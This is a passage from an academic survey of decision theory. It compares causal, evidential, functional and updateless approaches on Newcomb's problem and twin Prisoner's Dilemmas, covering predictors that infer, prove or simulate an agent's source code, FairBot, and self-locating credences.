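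Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* uses the same kind of analysis to defend cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It introduces equilibria in which the players' acts may be correlated, and finds that joint cooperation is the best of these for both players. Whether Spohn's 2012 argument supports cooperation depends on how the correlation arises. If the players can read each other's faces, one player's intention may influence what the other does, as it influences the forecast in his graph of Newcomb's problem. But the identical agents described earlier choose without communicating, and their acts match because they share a design. This design is a hidden factor behind both intentions, as in Eells's graph, so Spohn's procedure would erase its influence on the act, and each agent should defect.

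## Predictors who read or run the agent's source code

The identical agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma act alike because they share a design. If an agent is a computer program, its design is its source code, which determines what the program does with any input, and a predictor may have a copy of it. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, expects this to matter more for artificial agents than for people, because an artificial agent is far more likely to have copies and to run on code others can read.

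The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the agent's predisposition to the forecast but doesn't specify how the predictor learns the predisposition. If the predictor has the agent's source code, the graph can specify this.

### Inferring, proving and running

A predictor that has the agent's source code can infer the agent's behaviour from features of the code, prove a theorem about the code's output, or run the code and see what it does.

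To infer behaviour from features, the predictor needs experience with similar programs. It might know that programs from a certain company usually take both boxes. In Neal's realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor does the same with people by sorting them into categories. The weakness of this method is that programs can look different and behave identically. An extreme example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone adds a comment to one copy, the other will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what that copy does.

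A predictor that looks for proofs doesn't have this problem. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but in fact they cooperate:

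1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ will be true.
2. Peano arithmetic can prove everything in step 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ.
4. So a proof of φ exists, and both FairBots cooperate.

This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) puts it, they reason about each other's behaviour, not each other's syntax. A real program can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if each FairBot checks every proof up to a large enough maximum length.

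Running the code is simpler, but if two programs each try to run the other before choosing, neither finishes. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, observe that a successful simulation is a proof, since a record of every step establishes the output. But a proof can also skip steps that a simulation has to run. Suppose a program computes for an hour and then takes one box whatever the result. A predictor can prove that the program takes one box by showing that the computation ends and reading the last line of the code.

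### The physical graph in each case

If we draw only physical causes, the code is a common cause of the act and the forecast however the predictor uses it. One chain of arrows runs from the code through the original run of the program to the act. Another runs from the code to the forecast, and from there to the contents of the opaque box:

| What the predictor does | Chain from the code to the forecast |
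|---|---|
| Infers from features | Code → features the predictor notices → forecast |
| Proves a theorem | Code → proof the predictor finds → forecast |
| Runs the code | Code → output of the simulated run → forecast |

Intervening on the act removes the arrow into the act but does not change the chain leading to the forecast. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 in all three cases, even if the predictor is never wrong.

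It may seem that a proof should make a difference. If the predictor has proved that the program takes one box, how can the agent suppose that it takes both? But the theorem is about the program, while the act is a physical event. A hardware fault between the program's output and the robot's arm could make the arm pick up both boxes, and the theorem would still be true. The supposition is thus coherent, but it is an odd model of choice, because the agent chooses by running its program and not by malfunctioning. (Logical-causal models deal with this by adding a variable for the algorithm's output, which affects both the act and the forecast.)

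### The agent as the simulated run

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls predicting someone's choice in Newcomb's problem "you-complete", because a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of that person. This leads to an argument that followers of CDT should take one box after all. The argument leaves the physical graph unchanged but makes it uncertain which variable in it the agent sets.

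When a predictor runs the code, the graph contains two runs of one program. The output of the original run becomes the act, and the output of the simulated run becomes the forecast. Both runs must receive the same inputs, because a simulated run that received some clue about its situation might behave differently from the original and spoil the forecast. The agent therefore can't tell which run it is. If s is its credence that it is the simulation, CDT should choose the option a with the highest

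s · E[U | do(simulated output = a)] + (1 − s) · E[U | do(original act = a)]

Suppose that the agent cares about the original's winnings whichever run it is. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box, so the original gains $1,000,000. If it is the original, taking one box forgoes $1,000. One-boxing is better if

1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which holds when s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either run, one-boxing is better by $499,500.

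This result doesn't depend on what the agent expects the other run to do. Let p be the probability that the other run takes one box. When the agent is the simulation, the original receives on average $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − p) if the agent takes one box and $1,000(1 − p) if it takes both. The difference is $1,000,000 for any p.

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) uses the argument to answer a well-known case for two-boxing. In that case, a friend who can see inside the opaque box would want you to take both boxes, whatever he sees. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take only one.

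In his 2026 paper, Neal compares this calculation with EDT's. For a nearly perfect predictor, EDT says one-boxing is worth about $999,000 more than two-boxing, twice the difference under CDT. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about what both runs do, while a CDT agent counts only the effect of its own run. If both runs take one box, their contributions of $499,500 each add up to EDT's figure.

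The verdict becomes less stable if the program uses random numbers and the predictor runs it several times. In Neal's example, the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The agent is then the original with probability 1/4. If it is a simulation, its choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree. Let p now be the probability with which every run takes one box. The advantage of one-boxing is

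(3/4) · 2p(1 − p) · $1,000,000 − (1/4) · $1,000

If the agent is certain that the other runs will take one box, the advantage is −$250, so it should take both. Neal shows that the stable solution is to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. But the formula also gives −$250 when p is 0, so an agent that is certain the other runs will take both boxes should take both too. If they all reason this way, the original gets only $1,000.

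### Experience, concern and self-location

The argument that CDT agents should take one box relies on assumptions that are not part of CDT. One is that the simulation has experiences like the agent's own. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a system's mental states depend on how it works, not on what it is made of. Someone who thinks simulations have no experiences, but knows that he does, can conclude he is the original. In that case, Neal would treat the simulation like a forecast from categories and take both boxes.

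For software, it is also unclear how many agents there are. Neal notes that anyone with the right access can forecast a program's behavior perfectly by running an exact copy in the same artificial environment on a faster computer. But he isn't sure whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one, and he asks the same about a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors. If there is only one being, it can't wonder which of the two it is. Neal therefore leaves open whether an AI should choose as a person should.

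For CDT to recommend taking one box, the simulation must also care about the original. The predictor will probably shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen, so if it wants money only for itself, its choice doesn't matter to it. The agent should then choose as if it were the original, and CDT recommends taking both boxes for any s below 1. Neal finds such indifference hard to make sense of. He argues that everyone changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about the being he is at this moment would have no reason to care about his own future.

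With the usual payoffs and s equal to one half, the agent should take one box if it values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent for itself, so even a little concern is enough. The 2006 paper also suggests a version in which the agent already planned to give the money to charity, so that it has the same goal in both runs. But CDT takes an agent's utilities as given, so it gives a purely selfish agent no reason to adopt different ones.

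Finally, the agent needs a rule for assigning s. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails, it simulates the agent and bases the decision on the result. The agent therefore runs once on heads and twice on tails. This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, without remembering the earlier waking.

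"Halfers" say that the agent learns nothing about the coin from finding itself in front of the boxes, because that would happen either way. They keep the probability of tails at 1/2, and the agent is then the simulation with probability 1/4. "Thirders" give equal weight to each of the three possible runs, so s is 1/3. Both figures are far above 0.001, so a follower of CDT should take one box in either case.

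The rule matters when the two prizes are closer in size. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. Before the coin toss, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT also prefers one-boxing, since it causes an expected gain of $333,333 and an expected loss of $266,667. For a halfer, the expected gain is $250,000 and the expected loss is $300,000, so a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes.

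### Self-locating beliefs without simulations

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can always be reconciled with the policy that looks best in advance, given suitable beliefs about which run the agent is. They judge policies in advance by EDT's standard, so an agent's policy counts as evidence about what predictors and twins will do. For CDT to recommend a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that the best policy is ratifiable if the agent is a thirder and everything that depends on its policy is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors and twins that respond to the policy in more complicated ways.

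In their main example, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that prevents her from forming memories and has to choose twice. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations of her and one original, and give herself a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy to choose in advance, then passes CDT's test.

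But never cooperating also passes the test, and so does cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. They pass because the test detects only whether a small shift towards one of the acts would improve the expected result. Cooper and colleagues have shown that the best policy can satisfy CDT, but they haven't shown that an agent following CDT will find it.

Simulations, however many, can only approximate some patterns of dependence, such as those where F involves a square root. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose "Generalised Generalised Thirding", a rule that doesn't mention simulations. The agent's credence that it is a given predictor or twin depends on how often the agent expects that party to act and on a weight. Together with an assumption about how the agent's choice would change that party's behaviour, this weight must reproduce the party's actual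 response to small changes in the agent's policy. They prove that the best policy passes under this rule whenever these responses are differentiable.

In a variant of the earlier example, the 75% accurate predictor never simulates anyone. It fills the opaque box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box. The rule permits the agent to have a credence of 1/2 that it is the prediction. If it is, choosing one box instead of two raises the chance of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75. At that credence, with $1,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $250,000 and an expected cost of $500.

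An agent that expects to take one box could also have a credence of 2/3 that it is the prediction, and assume that its choice changes the chance of a full box by only 0.25. One-boxing then gains about $166,667 and costs about $333. Under both assignments, the gain is 500 times the cost. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many assignments satisfy their rule, so it is hard to regard these numbers as beliefs about where the agent is, since no evidence could favour 1/2 over 2/3. They work more like weights chosen to make CDT's calculation agree with the calculation done in advance.

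Cooper and colleagues offer a reason to take the identification more literally. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. The agent should then treat a prediction that always matches its act as a copy of itself. But a note with "one box" written on it would also match the act of an agent that takes one box, even though the note doesn't deliberate.

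### Deterministic twins

A critic of CDT can accept the whole argument about simulations and still object that CDT fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical deterministic agents, where either both get 2 or both get 1. Suppose each copy wants only its own payoff and neither knows which copy it is.

This uncertainty doesn't change what CDT recommends. Whichever copy the agent is, defecting causes it to get 1 more than cooperating would, so both copies defect. CDT also assigns actions values that differ from the payoffs the agent should expect. If the agent is 99% confident that its twin will defect, CDT values cooperating at 0.02, although the agent knows that it will get 2 if it cooperates.

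In Newcomb's problem, an agent's uncertainty about which run it is could change the verdict because it cared about the same person's money in both runs. The twins would cooperate too if both cared only about the payoff of one of them, say the one in the left-hand room. For an agent with a credence of 1/2 in being each copy, cooperating would then have a 1/2 chance of raising that payoff by 2 and a 1/2 chance of lowering it by 1, an expected gain of 0.5. This result depends on the shared goal, which a Prisoner's Dilemma normally excludes.

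The twins may also know which one they are, as in Cooper and colleagues' example of twins with differently coloured shoes. If the colour has no effect on how the twins reason, their choices still match, but a twin who sees that its shoes are red can rule out being the one in blue. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give credence to positions that conflict with what it observes. This allows CDT to recommend cooperation, but it requires the agent to give some credence to being someone it can see it is not.

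A committed causal decision theorist can accept that the twins should defect. Neal defends defection in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between two people, for much the same reasons he defends two-boxing against a predictor that uses categories. Defection is harder to accept for exact copies if one also thinks that a simulated copy should take one box, because the copies' choices match for the same reason in both cases.

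### A predictor that only proves

A predictor that finds a short proof of what the agent will do, without running its code, is a cleaner test of the simulation argument. No simulated run exists, so s is zero and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. An agent that accepts the argument should therefore take one box against a predictor that runs its code and both boxes against one that proves what it will do, even if both predictors are always right and offer the same prizes.

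FairBot is such a predictor. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues draw an analogy between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs that can read each other's code. A program that provably cooperates with FairBot gets a payoff of 2. A program that follows CDT treats FairBot's act as fixed and defects, so FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and also defects, leaving the program with a payoff of 1. The CDT program can't reason that it might be a simulation run by FairBot, because FairBot doesn't simulate its opponent.

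In practice, an agent may not know which method the predictor uses. Suppose the predictor runs the code once with probability r and otherwise uses a proof. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is then r/2, and a thirder's is r/(1 + r). With a million dollars at stake against a thousand, an agent that cares about the original does better by one-boxing if r is above about 0.2% for a halfer or 0.1% for a thirder. Such an agent should therefore take one box unless it is almost certain that nobody is running its code. This argument depends on the agent possibly being a simulation, so it no longer applies once the agent learns that the predictor used a proof.

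Generalised Generalised Thirding doesn't straightforwardly cover this predictor either. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. It can't prove this about a program that takes one box with probability 0.999, so the box stays empty. The chance of a full box jumps from 0 to 1 when the agent's probability of one-boxing reaches 1, whereas the theorem requires that chance to vary smoothly. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for some problems with such jumps, CDT can't approve of the best policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs, though this problem need not be one of them. An agent could still stipulate that it might be the predictor's conclusion and that its choice determines that conclusion, but this would require it to assign a probability to being a theorem.

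The agent may also be able to prove things about the predictor. The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* models a contest between a program with more computing power and one with stronger axioms. If the agent can prove that the box is full before it chooses, the boxes are in effect transparent, and under CDT it should again take the extra $1,000.

A defender of the simulation argument might reply that proving what a complicated agent does requires retracing its reasoning, which amounts to running it. This is sometimes true, as Duclaux and colleagues' remark about simulations suggests, but the program that computes for an hour and then takes one box anyway shows that it isn't always true. Other proofs fall between these two cases, following some of the agent's reasoning and skipping the rest. The agent's credence in being the simulation would then depend on how much the predictor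 skipped, even though that affects neither the forecast's accuracy nor the money in the boxes.

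## Treating an algorithm's output as the decision

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory all make the output of the agent's algorithm the decision node. When the agent supposes a different output, it also supposes that every copy of the algorithm would have produced that output and that every accurate forecast would have predicted it. All three theories therefore recommend one-boxing, whether the predictor simulates the agent or proves what its code will do. An agent that one-boxes only because it might be a simulated run has no reason to do so against the second kind of predictor.

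### The shared proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory, and Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 blog post. A follower of UDT chooses a whole policy, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later version in which the agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best outcome. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares give formulas that compare single acts, although they prefer a version that compares policies.

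Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. In their terms, both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. So does a scribe's copy of what one calculator shows. If both calculators are pink, that is only a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

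Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write FDT's formula in the same form as CDT's. If F is the output of the agent's algorithm in its present situation, the agent should choose the a with the highest

Σₒ P(o | do(F = a)) · U(o)

This formula uses a logical-causal graph, in which some arrows represent an algorithm's logical effects instead of physical causes. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to both the act and the prediction, so one-boxing scores higher than two-boxing whether the predictor ran the code or proved a theorem about it.

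EDT also favours one-boxing, but FDT ignores some correlations that EDT counts. Cheryl's potassium deficiency doesn't compute her decision, so under FDT she should eat the banana. The two theories differ more sharply in a blackmail case. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. If she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay, the predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000.

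Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. Under FDT, her output affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If the probability of termites is 10%, someone who would pay loses $100,900 on average (0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000), and someone who would refuse loses $100,000.

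### Two ways of changing a policy

Choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. MacDermott and colleagues describe twins with identical source code, which a compiler turns into the policy each twin follows. An intervention on "my policy" could then mean two things.

On the physical reading, the intervention changes the result of compiling the code for only one twin. The source code is a common cause of both policies, but no arrow runs from one policy to the other, so the other twin's policy does not change. Defecting is better by 1, as in CDT's usual calculation, so the agent should defect.

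On the logical reading, the intervention changes how the code compiles wherever anyone compiles it. The causal graph now has an arrow from the agent's policy to its twin's policy. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate.

Both graphs describe the same machines running the same code, and in both the twins' acts will match. They differ only in what stays fixed when the agent supposes a different policy. MacDermott and colleagues classify six theories by this difference and by whether the agent conditions on its observations. They call theories in which it does "updateful".

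| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT give different recommendations only in the twins problem. In both box problems, the agent's rule physically affects the forecast, so the logical reading does not change the recommendation.

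### The case from Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, the output of the man's algorithm determines both where he goes and where Death goes. Staying is therefore worth $0 and fleeing −$1, whatever he expects to do. He stays, without having to keep recalculating until his credences settle. Levinstein and Soares apply this reasoning even if Death merely looks him up in an appointment book. They argue that a reliable book lists Damascus because his algorithm outputs "stay".

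They add two variants to show that instability isn't CDT's only problem. In one, from Arif Ahmed, travel is free and the man can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Without the coin he will certainly die, and with it he has an even chance of living. If survival is worth $1,000, FDT values the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and the other options at $0. CDT treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice, so it values at least one city at $500 or more. It therefore recommends declining the coin, even though the man knows he will die without it.

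In the other variant, the man can stay, flee for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death meets him there, he gets to talk to the gods afterwards, which he values at $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

No matter where Death is, going to either city is better than climbing Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he gets $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. FDT and EDT both recommend climbing.

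These cases are less decisive than Levinstein and Soares suggest. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in cases like the random coin. They can say that the man who meets Death on Olympus would have lived if he had stayed in Damascus. A follower of FDT replies that Death would then have been in Damascus too. To decide who is right, we need to know what else would have been different if the algorithm's output had been different, which is the least developed part of FDT.

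### Which machines run the same algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein accept that a logical-causal model shares an old problem with CDT, which is how to represent a mass of transistors as a single node. The modeller must also distinguish algorithms from the machines that run them. If the opponent's programmer used a different language, or scrambled the code to hide how it works, the modeller still has to recognise that it is the same algorithm.

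Finding every exact copy would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They want a graph in which the opponent's act depends on the agent's algorithm and a random variable. On that graph, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But if the modeller draws logical arrows only to exact copies, the graph has no arrow to this opponent, and defecting is better by 1.

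This opponent's program refers to the agent, but a programmer who forecasts the agent's behaviour from a rough mental picture of it runs nothing that resembles the agent's code. Levinstein and Soares say that such a forecast should still vary with the agent's output, and acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms that nobody has yet supplied. They don't extend this claim to a predictor that uses only eye colour. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, a blue-eyed follower of FDT should take both too, because her eye colour doesn't depend on her algorithm.

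MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that most predictors would be more like one that asks only where people come from, having found that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT then seems to recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the motivation for FDT. A defender can accept this, since Levinstein and Soares already accept two-boxing when the predictor relies on eye colour.

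The place where MacAskill thinks the line would fall is harder to accept. Suppose some physical process causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in their boxes. Under FDT they should take both boxes. Now suppose someone inspects the process, works out what each person will do, and fills the boxes accordingly. FDT presumably now recommends taking one box. We can construct cases between these two in which the inspector understands less and less of what he is doing, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's recommendation.

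Many theories have thresholds, but the two options are almost equally good at an ordinary threshold. Here, with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing would jump from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better. A theory that treated similarity as a matter of degree could make the change gradual.

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a machine runs. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it computes the same thing as ours in a different notation, or something else, depends on whether people there use the sign for positive or negative numbers, so the machine's physical states alone don't determine its algorithm. With enough freedom in interpreting physical states, even part of the US economy might count as running the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to suppose that this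 part of the economy was different whenever it supposed a different output.

A practical answer is to count two processes as equivalent if someone can specify a translation that makes their inputs and outputs match, such as adding or removing the minus sign. The agent then doesn't have to determine which algorithm a machine really runs. It would use only translations that it can test and benefit from, and would otherwise follow CDT. This approach excludes the example of the US economy, because nobody has found a usable translation between it and a person's choices. It also excludes nationality, because a person's choice doesn't select it.

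This agent can also be unsure whether another process varies with its choice. Let q be its probability that the process does. Against a twin, cooperating gains 1 if the twin's choice varies with the agent's and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the agent should cooperate when q is above one half. In Newcomb's problem, with the usual payoffs and a predictor that is perfect if the link is real, one-boxing is better when q is above 0.001. The agent therefore doesn't need a precise theory of when two processes are the same to choose in Newcomb's problem, though it may need one against a twin.

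The proposal makes FDT easier to use but leaves part of the specification to the agent. Someone must decide how much testing is enough, and agents that are better at finding translations will get different advice from those that are worse at it. A match in behaviour isn't sufficient either, because a gene might match everyone's choices perfectly. To exclude the gene, the agent must judge that it would have been the same if the choice had been different.

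### Testing for a logical effect

A trial that assigns decision rules before the predictor examines anyone, like the one described earlier, can distinguish a gene from a predictor that reads code, because changing the rule would change the forecast but not the gene. The trial, however, tests a physical effect of the rule, which updateless CDT already takes into account.

The same experiment on one of two twins would show no effect on the other. Experimenters could instead edit the source code before compiling it into either twin's policy, and both twins would then change. That is also an ordinary physical intervention, and its result depends on which file they edit. If one twin runs a version that was translated into another programming language before the edit, that twin will not change, even though followers of FDT would want to count it as a copy.

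Giving both twins many new inputs would be more informative, because consistent agreement is good evidence that they compute the same function. But the function has only one output for each input, so no trial can show what the other twin would have done if the function had given a different output on the same input.

MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem". We can often imagine the world after a logical intervention, but they say no one can yet explain how to learn the intervention's effects from observation and experiment, even in principle. CDT can at least use randomised trials. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only the correlations between decision rules and outcomes. In their view, it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

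### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that needs no graph. It treats the whole environment as a program, E, which contains the agent's program, A, and outputs an outcome. It also needs a list of policies and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. The procedure is:

1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. For each policy in turn, check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A outputs this policy, then E outputs this outcome".
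3. If it does, return that policy and stop.
4. If no policy passes, move to the next best outcome and repeat.
5. If no outcomes remain, return the policy that comes first alphabetically.

They apply the procedure to a case in which a blackmailer has the agent's source code and predicts the agent perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he predicts that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the procedure starts with the best, 0. An agent that pays loses 100, so no proof links paying to 0. If A outputs "refuse", the blackmailer predicts "refuse" and doesn't release the virus. A proof therefore links refusing to 0, and the procedure returns "refuse". A CDT agent that found the virus already released would pay, because losing 100 is better than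 losing 150.

These steps improve on drawing the graph by hand because no one has to locate the agent inside E. If E contains a copy of A written in another language, the proof has to establish that the two programs have the same output, but the procedure requires only that the proof exist.

No computer could carry out the procedure, because that would require determining whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. The procedure also works poorly when payoffs depend on chance. Against the 80% copier, neither cooperating nor defecting guarantees a particular payoff, so there is no payoff to prove and the procedure chooses between them by alphabetical order.

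Skill at prediction can even be a disadvantage. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If the person knows that the program will predict her choice, she writes 9. The program predicts this, so its best choice is to write 1.

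A worse failure arises in a simple case. Let the policies High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and let A be a program that always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic can prove that A doesn't output Med. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever follows it, so Peano arithmetic can also prove "if A outputs Med, then E outputs 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best policy, with a supposed payoff of 3.

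The procedure avoids this error when it evaluates itself, assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. Suppose the procedure selected a policy that Peano arithmetic proves it will not output. It would then output that policy, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. So the procedure never selects such a policy, and the outcome that the proof derives from the selected policy does follow.

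That protects an agent that uses the procedure, but it doesn't explain in general what would happen if a program did something else. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if the program that always outputs Low "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. They conclude that logical implication may be the wrong way to formalise these suppositions. A version that maximised expected utility would have to condition on A's output instead, which brings back EDT's difficulty with acts of probability zero.

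### Supposing something impossible

The program that always outputs Low illustrates a problem for the whole family of theories. If a function outputs "defect" on some input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is always 7336. A follower of FDT who supposes that the function outputs "cooperate" is therefore supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

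The agent could suppose that it uses a different function, which is possible. But the predictor studied the agent's actual function, so replacing only the agent's function would not change the forecast. The agent would also have to suppose that the predictor predicted that the actual function would behave like the replacement, which brings back the original difficulty.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore regard the problem as technical. Useful heuristics exist, since mathematicians reason sensibly about the consequences of conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and people often work out how a different decision would have changed someone's prediction of them. But a mathematician exploring a false conjecture doesn't yet know it is false, whereas FDT must give an answer even for an agent that has worked out its own output.

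Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing impossible propositions. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT's output were "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. If the agent instead limits what follows, it must presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which logically rules out the output it is supposing. Its revised degrees of belief are then no longer ordinary probabilities, so theorems that assume them don't carry over to FDT.

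He also asks how far the supposition extends. Say FDT actually recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If we suppose that it recommends A in the first, does it still recommend B′ in the second? If not, an agent might have to choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A. This supposition isn't impossible, because such agents exist in other possible worlds. It would be enough for Newcomb's problem if the predictor detects what kind of agent it faces. It doesn't settle the case of the twins, because one twin could be the cooperating kind even if the other is not. We would have to stipulate that both are the same kind in the supposed situation, and deciding whether to do so is again the choice between the physical and logical readings.

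### Formal models that avoid logical interventions

Some recent work lets agents reason about copies and predictors without intervening on logic. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) predict their own acts as well as their observations, and are uncertain about themselves and their environment. They can infer that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations, and so treat their own cooperation as evidence that others will cooperate. This reasoning follows EDT. An agent that is unsure of its own acts can condition on any of them, which avoids the zero probabilities that worried Soares and Fallenstein. However, it has to learn which agents resemble it.

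*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that prepare for the worst case among a set of models. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

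p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's expected winnings in dollars are 10 times this probability, plus 1 − p for the chance of also taking the dollar. Raising p therefore increases expected winnings if 10(2α − 1) > 1, which means the predictor is more than 55% accurate. With a perfect predictor, always taking one box earns $10 and always taking both earns $1.

The infra-Bayesian agent selects the best policy here without anyone specifying what a logically impossible output would imply. But the researchers wrote the forecast's dependence on the policy into the model. Their result shows how an agent can use such a dependence. It doesn't show how the agent should recognise one in a world described only by its physics.

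### The bomb and the father

Even with a complete theory of logical effects, critics would object to some of FDT's verdicts. In MacAskill's best-known case, a person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

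FDT recommends that she take the left box, because if her algorithm's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken the left box too and there would be no bomb. Before the prediction, this policy is better than paying $100 unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But she can see the bomb in the left box, and MacAskill holds that people who are certain what each option will bring should take the best one. FDT violates this principle.

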